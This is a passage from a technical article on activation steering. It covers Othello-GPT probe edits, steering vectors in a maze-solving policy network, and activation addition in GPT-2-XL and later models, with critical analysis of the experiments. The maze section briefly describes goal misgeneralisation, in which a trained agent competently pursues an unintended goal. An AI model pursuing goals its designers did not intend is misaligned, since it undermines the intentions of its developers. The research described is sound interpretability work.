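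The experiment seemed to show that the model stored the board nonlinearly, in which case adding a fixed direction should fail. In 2023, Nanda found in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. The model predicts moves for both players, and it records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move.

To see why a linear probe fails here, let m be 1 if the disc on a square belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. For a disc that stays black, m is 1 before each of Black's moves and −1 before each of White's. A linear probe for "black" gives m a fixed weight, but the sign that weight needs depends on whose turn it is. A nonlinear probe can combine m with the information about whose turn it is.

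In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that, at the best layer, linear probes classifying squares as black, white or empty were right 75.0 per cent of the time, while nonlinear probes were right 98.7 per cent of the time. Linear probes classifying squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" reached 99.6 per cent.

These probes also provide directions that can be added to the activations. Nanda first reversed the activations' component along one such direction after a middle layer, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new board. He described this as the weakest part of his work, because it needed some tuning and he had looked only at individual cases. Nanda and colleagues then ran a full test on the 1,000 boards that Li and colleagues had used. To change the owner of a disc, they added a multiple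 of the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" on that square at every layer. They compared the N legal moves on the new board with the model's top N predictions and counted the wrong inclusions and omissions. The model averaged 2.72 errors without an edit, 0.12 with the gradient method and 0.10 with addition.

Addition therefore worked as well as several rounds of gradient descent, and it is easier to interpret. Nanda had distrusted the original edit because an optimiser can push activations far from anything the model normally computes. Adding a fixed direction constrains the edit much more. Finding that direction still required training probes on about 100,000 samples with known board states.

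*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports a further test of adding linear directions one layer at a time. The additions changed the predicted move only at certain layers, and the model seemed to develop and use its representation of the board about halfway through. Nanda warned against reading too much into such a small model. Othello has far fewer possible states than language, and every position has one correct board to check a probe against.

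## From a maze-solving agent to activation addition in GPT-2

Changing the board in Othello-GPT by simple addition still required trained probes to supply the directions. In March 2023, Turner and a small team described a way to get a direction from a maze-solving network without training anything. They ran the network on two inputs that differed in one respect, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and used the difference as a steering vector. Two months later, they did the same with pairs of prompts in GPT-2-XL.

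### The maze network

In the game, a mouse moves through a maze on a 25 by 25 grid and earns a reward for reaching the cheese. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 networks on it to study goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The networks are convolutional, which means they process an image with small filters that slide across it. Each layer's activations therefore form grids, called channels, that roughly keep the layout of the picture. Turner's team chose a network with 3.5 million weights whose training mazes had cheese only in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes fetched it and sometimes ran past it towards the top right.

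*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) later described these experiments more fully. It focused on mazes with a decision square, a fork where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner separate. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes, and did so more often when the cheese was near the fork and near the corner. A statistical model using three such distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4 per cent of the time.

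### The cheese vector

About halfway through the network there are 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 numbers in all. To compute the cheese vector, the team put the mouse on its starting square, ran the network once with the cheese in the maze and once without it, and subtracted:

v_cheese = A(maze with cheese) − A(same maze without cheese)

They then subtracted this fixed vector from the activations at every step the mouse took. At the starting square, the result is A(maze without cheese), the same as if someone had deleted the cheese from the picture. On every other square, the mouse's new position has changed the activations, so the subtraction is no longer guaranteed to match deleting the cheese.

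Across 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector lowered the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork from 0.81 to 0.03. General damage to the network is an unlikely explanation, because the mouse still ran competently to the top right, whereas a random vector with entries of similar size made its moves incoherent. But adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse seek cheese any more than before.

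Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, suggested that the vector controls whether the network registers cheese at one particular place. On this account, subtracting the vector hides the cheese, while adding it makes little difference because it only strengthens a signal that is already there. If he was right, a vector from one maze should work in another only when the cheese is in about the same place. Mini and colleagues found that the vector did transfer only when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Subtracting the vector also produced the same moves as removing the cheese from the picture in some mazes, but not in others. They judged both points by looking at individual mazes and gave no success rate. Still, the explanation accounts for both the weak effect of adding the vector and its limited transfer, and it implies that the vector doesn't change the mouse's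 pursuit of cheese it can see.

### The top-right vector

One member of the team objected that if the method were generally useful, there should be more than one such vector. Turner had already failed to find others in January, and he decided that another day without success would make him much more pessimistic. He thought for five minutes and tried his first idea, which worked, though he had given it a 30 per cent chance.

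The idea came from an observation of Grietzer's that the mouse was more strongly drawn to the top right when the maze had an open path closer to the actual corner. Turner therefore opened a path to the corner in a copy of the maze and subtracted the activations for the original:

v_top-right = A(maze with a path to the corner) − A(original maze)

(The formula in Mini and colleagues' main text has the two mazes the other way round, but their appendix agrees with Turner's order.)

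Adding this vector attracted the mouse to the corner, even in mazes where it had previously stopped at a dead end lower down. Subtracting it had almost no effect, whereas the cheese vector had an effect when subtracted but almost none when added. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network represents how much priority the corner has and that the vector raises this priority. That doesn't explain the asymmetry, since subtracting the vector should then lower the priority. Turner wrote that he wished he knew the reason.

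The vector's strength mattered less than one might expect. In one maze, adding it at half strength had a minor effect and adding it at full strength had a strong one, but five times full strength did not do much more. The mouse's behaviour was still roughly sensible at ten times and broke down at twenty. The vector also transferred more widely than the cheese vector. A vector computed in a large maze drew the mouse to the corner of a different maze, but a vector from a very small maze sent it to the middle of a larger one. In some small mazes the vector had no effect.

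Adding the top-right vector and subtracting the cheese vector at the same time produced both effects. Turner also tried the cheese vector on Langosco's other networks. Judging by eye, he found that it worked on every network that ever went out of its way for cheese, with one ambiguous case, so the result was not specific to the first network the team picked.

### Redirecting the mouse with one activation

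Grietzer looked through the channels that the cheese vector changed and found that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. When the team moved the cheese, the positive values moved with it. They found eleven such channels by inspection.

Mini and colleagues checked the eleven channels by replacing their activations with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11 per cent. The channels therefore carry information about where the cheese is, but judging by the 11 per cent, they seem to carry something else as well.

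They then picked one position in channel 55 and set its activation to 5.5, about nine times the usual value at the cheese. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This fits Grietzer's explanation of the cheese vector, since a strong signal where there was no cheese redirected the mouse, while strengthening the signal at the real cheese did little.

To measure how well this controlled the mouse, they removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct route (0.6 for two moves with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4). In 13 by 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 with channel 55 alone and 0.695 with all eleven channels. At 0.647 per move, the mouse would complete a ten-move route without a wrong move or pause only about 1.3 per cent of the time, although it might still arrive after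 a detour. Squares far from the usual path to the top right were harder to reach. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

### The bet on language models

Turner proposed that the same technique would work far beyond mazes. His "algebraic value editing conjecture" was that one could deeply change a model's behaviour without retraining it. For example, one might run a language model on two prompts, one inviting nice answers and the other nasty ones, and add the difference in activations to later runs. He first gave a 60 per cent chance that this could quickly change a language model's tendencies. He lowered it to 35 per cent on 4 March 2023 because several other maze vectors had failed, then raised it to 65 per cent on 9 March after further results and some reading of related work.

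The maze results were weak evidence for such a broad claim. They came from one family of small networks playing one game, and most of the contrasts Turner tried didn't work. He also listed reasons to be surprised that any did, including the network's many nonlinear steps and its lack of a residual stream running all the way through. GPT-2 has such a stream, which makes addition a more natural operation there.

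In one respect, however, mazes are easier than language, because two maze pictures can be identical except for the cheese, much like White's photographs and their blurred copies. Mini and colleagues call their two mazes a "contrast pair", a term from a 2022 paper by Collin Burns and colleagues on finding what language models represent as true.

### Activation addition step by step

The version for language models needs two steering prompts, p₊ for the wanted property and p₋ for its opposite or for something neutral. The user also chooses an injection layer l and a coefficient c. Turner and colleagues then proceed as follows:

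1. Pad the shorter steering prompt on the right until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on p₊ and record the residual stream just before layer l, at every position.
3. Do the same for p₋.
4. Subtract the second recording from the first, position by position, and multiply the result by c.
5. Run the user's prompt as far as layer l and add the result to the stream, starting from the front.
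6. Let the remaining layers run as usual and generate text.

For each position i that the steering prompts cover, the new stream is

h′_i = h_i + c(h₊,i − h₋,i)

where all the vectors come from the same layer. Positions further along keep their original h_i. The steering vector is thus really a short sequence of vectors, one for each position.

The algorithm also lets the user line up the vectors with a later part of the prompt. Turner and colleagues tried the middle and the end in one experiment, but they normally started from the front. They usually searched values of l from 6 to 24 and c from 3 to 20, and found that settings that worked well for one use tended to work for others.

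Suppose the stream had only two entries instead of 1,600, and the first happened to track affection. The user's prompt is "I hate you because", the steering prompts are "Love" and "Hate", and c is 2. With invented activations, the calculation is:

| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | start token | I | hate | you | because |
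| h | (9, 4) | (1, 2) | (−2, 3) | (0, 1) | (1, 3) |
| p₊ | start token | Love | (space) | | |
| h₊ | (9, 4) | (3, 5) | (2, 4) | | |
| p₋ | start token | H | ate | | |
| h₋ | (9, 4) | (1, 4) | (−1, 4) | | |
| 2(h₊ − h₋) | (0, 0) | (4, 2) | (6, 0) | | |
| h′ | (9, 4) | (5, 4) | (4, 3) | (0, 1) | (1, 3) |

The stream at "because", which predicts the next word, is still (1, 3) when it enters layer l. But from that layer on, attention at "because" uses keys and values computed from the altered streams at "I" and "hate", so the prediction can change. Every word the model generates afterwards can change in the same way.

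This may also be why the steering prompts don't have to match the user's prompt word for word. In the example, the activations for "Love" are added at the position of "I", an unrelated word. An attention head can read from any earlier position, whereas each filter in the maze network passes information only to neighbouring points, so a cheese vector has to line up with the cheese.

### Padding, position 0 and ordinary prompts

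GPT-2 has a single token for "Love" but splits "Hate" into "H" and "ate". Without padding, the method would subtract the activations for "ate" at position 2 and add nothing to balance them. The team got better results when they padded "Love" with a space.

The split also affects what the vector contrasts at each position. Because attention heads can't draw on later tokens, the stream at "H" contains no trace of the "ate" that follows. At position 1, the vector is therefore the difference between "Love" and a capital H. It can contrast the two whole words only at position 2, where the stream at "ate" can draw on "H" and the stream at the space can draw on "Love". Spaces and capitals also matter because they can change how a word is split. The word "weddings" with a space in front is one token, while "Weddings" without one becomes "W", "edd" and "ings".

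Position 0 always holds the start token. No tokens come before it, so the model computes the same stream there for every prompt. The difference between paired prompts is therefore exactly zero at this position, and adding it changes nothing there. Adding "Love" alone would multiply the stream at position 0 by 1 + c. Layer l would still receive the same input there, because GPT-2 normalises each layer's copy of the stream, but the later layers' outputs would be smaller relative to the enlarged stream.

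An ordinary prompt is an activation addition at layer 0 with a coefficient of 1. If the residual stream starts at zero at every position, adding the embeddings of "I hate you because" before the first layer and running the model gives exactly the normal computation for that prompt. Activation addition generalises this by allowing other layers, other coefficients and combinations of several prompts. Most of these combinations have no equivalent in words, since a prompt can't contain a token minus three times. The equivalence at layer 0 therefore doesn't imply that an addition at layer 6 acts like extra words in the prompt.

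### Is the subtraction necessary?

The reason for using a pair of prompts is that an activation contains much besides the wanted property. In the example, the second entry is about the same for both steering prompts, so it has little to do with love. Adding 2h₊ alone would raise this entry from 2 to 12 at "I" and from 3 to 11 at "hate". With the pair, it rises only from 2 to 4 at "I" and stays at 3 at "hate". But while the smile vector was averaged over thousands of examples, a single pair of prompts involves no such averaging, so every accidental difference between the two prompts remains in the vector.

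In the team's experience, pairs damaged the model's abilities less than single prompts did, and even subtracting the activations for a space helped. When they added "Love" alone before layer 6, they got rather unloving text, but they used a coefficient of 10, compared with 5 for "Love" minus "Hate", and the higher coefficient may have been the cause. When a reader asked for evidence, the team referred to early tests with other prompts but had no experiment to cite. Their preference for pairs is an impression from many trials, which is useful as practical advice but doesn't show how large the benefit is.

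The reader then compared both versions at a coefficient of 5, rating the texts without knowing which version had produced them. The reader rated "Love" alone more loving 15 times and the pair more loving 12 times, with several ties, and rated each version more coherent 13 times.

The equal coefficients and blind ratings make this comparison fairer than the team's illustration. If the two versions were equally loving, the 27 decided cases would split at least as unevenly as 15 to 12 about 70 per cent of the time. The result therefore doesn't suggest that the pair is better, but a comparison this small could easily miss a moderate advantage. It also reflects one person's judgement of one pair of words, while the team's impression came from other pairs.

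Subtracting "Hate" removes what the two prompts have in common, as subtracting a space would, and also pushes the stream away from hatred. Neither comparison separates these two effects. To tell them apart, someone would have to compare "Love" alone, "Love" minus a space and "Love" minus "Hate", with all three vectors scaled to the same length.

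## What the GPT-2 experiments showed

Turner's team first tested activation addition on GPT-2-XL by steering it and reading what it wrote. In May 2023, they presented ten steering vectors that worked, along with several that didn't, and said that finding each one took only a few minutes. Three of the successes were:

| Steering prompts | Layer | Coefficient | User's prompt | Start of a steered continuation |
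|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Love" − "Hate" | 6 | 5 | I hate you because | "you're a wonderful person" |
| "I talk about weddings constantly" − "I do not talk about weddings constantly" | 20 | 4 | I went up to my friend and said | a promise to discuss "the wedding in this episode" |
| "Anger" − "Calm" | 20 | 10 | I think you're | "a disgrace" |

Without steering, GPT-2-XL continued the same prompts with "you're a coward", "I'm sorry, I can't help you", and a remark that someone was being too harsh.

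The team picked each of these continuations as the best of three samples, with the sampling settings held fixed, so they are not typical. For their opening example, in which "I hate you because" leads to "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever", they picked from thirty because they wanted a striking change of sentiment without swearing. Picking this way can make a weak vector look reliable. If a vector worked in one sample out of ten, at least one of three samples would succeed 27 per cent of the time, and at least one of thirty would succeed 96 per cent of the time.

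*Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), the first version of *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, reprinted the best-of-thirty example. It described its samples as coming from "one run of top-3 sampling", which normally means drawing each token from the three most likely. A reader of that description could easily miss that anyone had selected the examples.

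Both steering prompts for the wedding vector mention weddings, yet subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's doesn't cancel the topic. Turner and colleagues take the vector's success as a sign that the method works above the level of single tokens. But in the pair they demonstrated, "weddings" is at position 4 in one prompt and position 6 in the other. At position 4, the method subtracts the activations for "talk" from those for "weddings", so the topic remains. Their argument would be stronger for the pair they use to explain it, "I love talking about weddings" and "I hate talking about weddings", where "weddings" is at the same position in both.

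Some other successes were only partial. The vector "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" minus "The Eiffel Tower is in France", added at layer 24 with a coefficient of 10, placed the tower's visitors in the Vatican in one sample, in Florence in another and in the French Quarter of New Orleans in a third. Slightly different wordings worked much less well, and the team didn't know why. They also tried to stop GPT-2-XL from writing about injuries, using the prompt "I NEVER talk about people getting hurt" and its opposite. In a story about a rock flying towards a child, the steered model wrote that the rock "was never talked about", repeating words from the prompt without really following their meaning.

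### What didn't work

The team spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2-XL write in French. "Je m'appelle" minus "My name is", added at layer 6 with a coefficient of 5, produced only English sentences about a mare called an "appelle".

A reader soon had more success with GPT-2-small, using 56 additions made from sentences that began in English and switched to French at different points. Each addition had a coefficient of 1. Given an English passage about a mayor of Detroit, the steered model continued in something that looked like French but contained many invented words. GPT-2-small's poor French was part of the problem, since the unsteered model continued a French version of the passage with a nonsensical mixture of French and Spanish.

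The team then tried the reader's additions in GPT-2-XL. They still worked with a coefficient of about 0.8 each, but not with 0.5. At such strengths, the additions probably made up more than 90 per cent of the residual stream at the positions they affected, so the team suspected that they were overwriting the prompt. The larger model's French wasn't coherent either. The reader had shown that steering could change the output's language, but nobody had yet made GPT-2 switch to coherent French.

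Conditional instructions failed more completely. The team wanted GPT-2-XL to follow the word "goose" with a scream, so they added the activations for a prompt stating this rule and subtracted those for "I can say goose", at layer 10 with a coefficient of 7. Given a prompt about geese in New York's parks, the model produced ungrammatical text about dying and showed no sign of having adopted the rule. The team could make a model mention the content of a steering prompt regardless of what the user had written, but they couldn't make it behave differently depending on the circumstances.

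Small changes to the steering prompts could also make a vector ineffective. "Anger" minus "Calm" worked, but a lower-case version had little effect at the same coefficient. The team checked whether the lower-case vector was too short, but it was about as long as the prompt's own activations.

### Why a coefficient of 2,000 can be harmless

GPT-2-XL still wrote fairly coherent text about being refused a job when "Anger" minus "Calm" was added at layer 20 with a coefficient of 2,000, but the wedding vector from the table made its output ungrammatical at a coefficient of just 100. The team said they couldn't explain the difference.

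Normalisation explains why a coefficient of 2,000 isn't much worse than one of 100. At a coefficient of 1, the anger vector is about as long as the residual stream vector it is added to. If we ignore the angle between them, the anger vector makes up about 91 per cent of the next layer's input at a coefficient of 10, 99 per cent at 100, and 99.95 per cent at 2,000. Raising the coefficient beyond 100 therefore changes the normalised input very little.

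The number of positions overwritten probably explains the rest. "Anger" and "Calm" have two tokens each, so their vector overwrote only two positions at the start of a long prompt about a dead dog and a refused pay rise. The wedding vector covered seven of the eight words in "I went up to my friend and said", leaving the model with hardly any of the prompt. A reader discussing the team's results similarly concluded that a huge addition does little harm if the rest of the text doesn't depend on the positions it overwrites.

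### Random vectors and transplanted embeddings

To test whether any large disturbance would change GPT-2-XL's output, which would make the steering prompts less important than they seemed, the team added random vectors scaled to the length of the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector at each position. At a coefficient of 1, they saw no change in the kind of text the model wrote. At a coefficient of 10, the strength at which the anger vector works, the content shifted (the model began to call Shrek "she"), but the text was about as coherent as before.

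GPT-2-XL evidently tolerates a lot of noise, unlike the maze network, where a random vector with entries of similar size made the mouse's moves incoherent. This tolerance helps explain why adding a crude difference between two prompts leaves GPT-2-XL's grammar intact. Across dozens of prompts, Turner and colleagues found that a random vector changed the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did, as measured by KL divergence, so size alone can't explain the anger vector's effect on the text.

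The team also tested how much of the vector comes from the words themselves and how much from the layers that process them. They took the difference between the embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm", before any layer had processed them, and added it at layer 20 with a coefficient of 10. As far as they could tell, the text became no angrier. But residual stream vectors are much shorter before the first layer than at layer 20, so the added vector may have been too weak.

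To address this objection, the team did a second transplant, recording the difference just before layer 2 and again adding it at layer 20. Some samples became clearly angrier, while others stayed friendly. Multiplying the vector by about 2.9, to match the length of the normal layer-20 vector, increased the effect, but the normal vector's effect was still stronger. Layers 2 to 19 therefore contribute something besides length. All of these judgements come from reading samples. The transplanted vectors were also sensitive to wording, as they had some effect after "I think you're a" but hardly any after "I think you're", where the normal vector still worked.

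The team also tried adding only part of a vector. They took the "wedding" minus a space vector, at layer 6 with a coefficient of 4, kept the first few hundred of its 1,600 entries and set the rest to zero. Turner put the chance of failure at 75 per cent, because he expected half a vector to point in an extremely different direction from the whole. But if a vector's length is spread evenly over its entries, the first half is only 45 degrees from the whole, and the first 70 per cent is about 33 degrees from it.

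For five of the six prompts, wedding words appeared only when the vector had at least 60 per cent of its entries, and they generally became more frequent as more entries were included. For "I went up to my friend and said", they were most frequent at 70 per cent. The team thought this might mean that certain entries carry the wedding topic. A reader suggested that the full vector was too strong for that prompt, which one could test by lowering the coefficient.

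### Measuring the effect with perplexity

The team also measured how steering changed GPT-2-XL's predictions, rather than only reading samples. They first used the prompt "I'm excited because I'm going to a" and added the activations for "weddings" minus those for a space at layer 16, with a coefficient of 1. "Wedding" became the most likely next word. Its probability rose more than tenfold, as did that of "br", the first token of "bridal", while "game", "movie" and "conference" became less likely. "Wedding" contributed 0.781 to the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered predictions, over 30 times as much as any other token.

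They then asked GPT-4 for a summary of recent trends in the wedding industry and another of trends in shipping. They split both into sentences and had GPT-2-XL predict each one with and without the vector. They left out the first two positions, because the vector directly disrupts predictions at the position where it is added and the model never samples from that position when it continues a prompt.

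Adding the vector lowered perplexity on the wedding sentences at every layer except layer 0. Before about layer 9, it also made the shipping sentences noticeably less likely, which suggests that it made the model more likely to bring up weddings in any context. From layer 10 to layer 17, it lowered perplexity on the wedding sentences with little effect on the shipping sentences. At the last layers, it had little effect on either. Perplexity on descriptions of Macedonia and a recipe for vegan banana bread followed the same pattern across layers as perplexity on the shipping sentences.

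The team also varied the coefficient. At layer 16, the effect on wedding sentences grew until the coefficient reached about 3, and above that the vector began to harm predictions on the shipping sentences. At layer 6, higher coefficients soon harmed those predictions. Several of the demonstrations used stronger settings, including "Love" minus "Hate", with a coefficient of 5 at layer 6. The team acknowledged that some of these had probably damaged the model's abilities. The layer 16 results are good evidence that the wedding vector has few side effects at low coefficients, but they don't show that the stronger settings had equally few.

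A test on sentiment gave a weaker result. The team took Yelp reviews of one buffet restaurant in Las Vegas, 100 each of negative, neutral and positive, and added "worst" minus a blank prompt with a coefficient of 1. At nearly every layer, this favoured sentences from negative reviews over neutral ones, and neutral over positive. But even for the negative reviews, perplexity fell by only about 4 per cent at best, and from layer 4 onwards it fell for all three groups. A word such as "worst" may simply suggest that the text is a review. Subtracting an opposite such as "best", instead of a blank prompt, might have removed this broader effect.

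### Does steering only insert extra words?

The vector for "weddings" may simply make GPT-2-XL behave as if someone had typed "weddings" into the prompt. Some of the demonstrations fit this idea. When steered with a sentence about weddings, the model wrote "I'm going to talk about weddings a lot", which repeats a phrase from that sentence. The team also added a strong wedding vector to the last word of "I went up to my friend and said". Four of the five most likely next words were then "party", "ceremony", "dress" and "photographer". A reader pointed out that these words normally follow "wedding". At that position, the model was evidently predicting what follows "wedding" rather than what follows "said".

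Adding the vector so late in the prompt made many continuations ungrammatical. In a separate comparison with a coefficient of 1, continuations averaged 0.70 wedding words when the team added the vector at the front, 0.81 in the middle and 0.87 at the end. But only the front and middle versions gave coherent text.

To test the idea directly, Turner and colleagues compared steering with prepending the word "weddings" to each sentence. In the steered version, they prepended a space instead, and added "weddings" minus a space on top of it at layer 16, with a coefficient of 1. The ratios of steered or prompted perplexity to normal perplexity were:

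| | Activation addition | Prepending "weddings" |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences about weddings | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.994 | 1.132 |

The two methods helped about equally with wedding sentences, but the extra word raised perplexity on unrelated sentences by 13 per cent, and the vector did not. The team concluded that steering is not equivalent to inserting tokens. (They first described the sentences as the ones that GPT-4 had written, while the paper's list of experiments gives the source as OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.)

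The arithmetic suggests a narrower conclusion. Since attention heads look only backwards, the stream at position 1 depends only on the start token and the token at position 1. In the steered version, that token is a space. Adding the vector at layer 16 therefore gives

h′ = h(space) + h(weddings) − h(space) = h(weddings)

From layer 16 onwards, position 1 holds exactly what it would hold if the prompt began with "weddings". Steering in this test did insert the word, but the first 16 layers didn't process it. If both ratios use the same baseline, the harm to unrelated sentences must come from how those early layers process an out-of-place word. That fits the layer sweep, where early additions also made the shipping sentences less likely.

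This exact match depends on using a coefficient of 1 and adding the vector to a space token. When "Anger" minus "Calm" is added to other words at a coefficient of 10, no token would give the same activations, and the transplants show that the raw embeddings don't account for the effect. The team also took it as evidence against copying that the Eiffel Tower vector led GPT-2-XL to write "Eiffel Tower" with capitals when the user's prompt had none. But the capitals also appear in the steering prompts and in one of the unsteered samples.

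The test also leaves open how steering compares with good prompting. Its prompt was the bare word in front of an unrelated sentence, and the team acknowledged that nobody who wanted text about weddings would write that. They suggested that a sensible user would write an instruction such as "In the following text, talk about weddings a lot," but didn't include one in the comparison.

Even if a steering vector doesn't act like the words it came from, some other text might have the same effect. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, tested this on Gemma-2-2B, a chat model newer than GPT-2, using a mean-difference vector for answering in German. With the vector added, the model answered 90.0 per cent of 30 English prompts in German. Akar then used an optimiser to find, for each prompt, a short extra input that would produce similar activations. With these inputs,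 the model answered in German 86.7 per cent of the time.

The gap is one answer across 30 prompts. For this behaviour, input text can do nearly everything the vector does, although finding that text took a search guided by the vector's own activations. This counts somewhat against Turner and colleagues' hypothesis that activation additions may affect properties that prompts can't reach. But answering in German is an easy case for prompting, because a user can just ask for it.

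### Web text and general knowledge

The first version of the paper repeated the wedding test on a much larger scale. Turner and colleagues sampled 300,000 documents from OpenWebText, half of which contained at least one of nine words such as "bride", "married" and "honeymoon". They grouped the documents by how often these words occurred and computed, for each group,

perplexity ratio = exp(−average change in log-probability)

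(The paper's printed formula has the minus sign outside the exponential, which would make every ratio negative.) The vector improved the model's predictions more on documents with more wedding words, and left predictions on unrelated documents roughly unchanged. Part of this improvement is automatic, because a vector that raises the probability of "wedding" will lower perplexity on any document that uses the word often.

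The average log-probability of "bride", one of the tokens that changed most, rose by 1.62, which corresponds to about five times its normal probability. "Wedding", "married" and "dress" were also among the tokens that rose most, but so were "OG" and "08", which have no obvious connection with weddings. The largest decreases were much smaller and had no common theme.

The team generated 200 continuations of "I went up to my friend and said" for each layer, steering with "weddings" and a blank counterpart at a coefficient of 1. At layer 6, the best layer, over 90 per cent contained a wedding word, compared with about 2 per cent without steering. This is the clearest measure of success in the GPT-2 experiments, but it covers only one prompt and one topic. The continuations also probably resembled each other, because each token was drawn only from the most likely options that together make up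 30 per cent of the probability. The team's earlier comparison of positions also used layer 6 and a coefficient of 1, but with the singular "wedding". It gave an average of 0.70 wedding words per continuation, so at most 70 per cent of those continuations can have contained one.

Adding the vector at layer 6 worked best for getting GPT-2-XL to mention weddings. It also made sentences about shipping less likely, so layer 6 was not the best choice for leaving the model's other predictions unchanged.

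Activation Addition used 29,774 sentences from ConceptNet, a collection of everyday facts, to test whether steering harms general knowledge. The model has to supply the missing last word of each sentence, such as "water" after "A salad spinner is used to remove". Adding the wedding vector made almost no difference to how often the right word was among the model's top K predictions, for a range of K. This supports the claim that steering can leave unrelated abilities intact, but the test covered only the wedding vector, not the anger or love vectors, which were used at higher strengths.

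### Results on newer models

The first version of the paper left steering other models to future work. The latest version adds experiments on several, including GPT-J, which Hernandez and colleagues had edited. The wedding vector had similar effects on GPT-J, again making wedding-related tokens more likely.

Turner and colleagues took five selected examples that had worked on GPT-2-XL and tried them on Llama-1-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights. "Love" minus "Hate" worked, and so did a vector contrasting the intent to praise with the intent to hurt. The anger vector, the Eiffel Tower vector and the vector against describing injuries all failed. The team used the same layers and coefficients as for GPT-2-XL, so searching for new ones might have made some of these three work.

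The latest version also reports tests on standard benchmarks, using "Love" minus "Hate" to steer two Meta models, OPT (6.7 billion weights) and Llama 3 (8 billion). Meta released Llama 3 in 2024, so the tests on it date from that year or later. For toxicity, the models continued openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection designed to test for toxic continuations. For sentiment, they continued film reviews from IMDB, and a separate classifier judged whether the sentiment had changed.

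| Model | Toxicity compared with no steering | Change from negative to positive compared with no steering |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 17% lower | 21 points higher in the appendix, 12 in the results table |
| Llama 3 | 5% lower | 25 points higher |

The paper calls the sentiment gains absolute, which suggests the toxicity reductions are relative to the unsteered level. Turner and colleagues describe both reductions as statistically significant, but a drop of 5 per cent is small in practice. The two figures for OPT's sentiment gain don't agree, and the lower is a little over half the higher.

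Steering also made continuations slightly less fluent and less relevant to the prompt in the toxicity tests, and more so in the sentiment tests. The experiments measured fluency by another model's perplexity on the continuation, and relevance by comparing the embeddings of the prompt and the continuation. Some loss of relevance is unavoidable, since a positive continuation of a negative review doesn't fit its opening.

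On OPT, PREADD-S was more successful than activation addition at changing sentiment, both from negative to positive and from positive to negative. PREADD-S adjusts the output probabilities by comparing the model's predictions with and without an extra prompt. Turner and colleagues reply that the competing methods seem to sacrifice fluency and relevance for control.

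## What changed when a fixed vector replaced the gradient

The Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM) of Dathathri and colleagues, the optimised vectors of Subramani and colleagues and the activation addition of Turner and colleagues all make the same kind of edit:

h′ = h + δ

Here h stands for the activations that each method edits, and δ is what it adds to them. The methods differ in where δ comes from and how long it lasts.

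| | PPLM | Optimised steering vector | Activation addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does δ change? | Cached keys and values in every layer | Usually the stream in one layer, at the start token or at every position | The residual stream before one layer, usually at the first few positions |
| Where does δ come from? | The gradient of an attribute score | Gradient descent on the probability of one sentence | The difference between the activations for two prompts |
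| How long does δ last? | One token | Indefinitely, but it only reproduces its own sentence | Indefinitely, on any prompt |
| What does it cost, and what limits the damage? | Three to ten forward and backward passes per token; two safeguards keep the text close to GPT-2's own | Up to 500 forward and backward passes per sentence; nothing limits the damage when the vector is shifted | Two short forward passes and a search for settings; only a low coefficient limits the damage |

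### What a fixed vector takes for granted

Let s(h) be the score to raise, such as the log-probability of affectionate words, and let g(h) be its gradient at the activations h. For a small δ,

s(h + δ) ≈ s(h) + g(h)·δ

PPLM recomputes g(h) as the text grows, so its δ always suits the current text. A fixed δ raises the score on a new input only if g(h)·δ is positive there. It must have a similar effect on many inputs, though it doesn't have to be the best direction for any one of them. Turner and colleagues explicitly assume that the direction for love versus hate stays approximately the same across a broad class of inputs.

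This is a version of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent properties of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and found that researchers define it inconsistently. In its strong form, the hypothesis covers every property a network uses, which several studies contradict. In GPT-2-small, for example, the days of the week lie on a circle. If the days are evenly spaced, the step from each day to the next points in a different direction and the seven steps add up to zero, so averaging them to get a single vector that moves any day forward by one gives the zero vector.

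The weak form is only the claim that some properties have directions. Lee and colleagues point out that this is very hard to refute, because anyone can reply that a counterexample wasn't one of the "some". They propose that each claim should specify one model, one place in it, one property and one set of inputs. Activation addition needs only a claim of this kind, for instance about love and hate at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL on the prompts the user cares about. So a working vector for weddings is little evidence about whether one for French will work.

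### Reading, changing and using a direction

Even for a single property, the hypothesis can mean any of three things, none of which guarantees the others: a linear probe can read the property from the activations, adding a vector can change the property in the output, or the model itself uses the property's direction when it computes its output.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) works out how the direction that reads a concept is related to the direction that changes it at a model's final layer. The two can differ. Suppose, as an invented example, that the stream has two entries, and the output matrix reads gender ("king" or "queen") along (1, 0) and language (English or French) along (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) raises both scores by 1, while adding (1, −1) raises the gender score by 1 and leaves the language score unchanged.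 The direction that reads gender is also the gradient of the gender score, so following the gradient raises that score fastest but also changes the language score.

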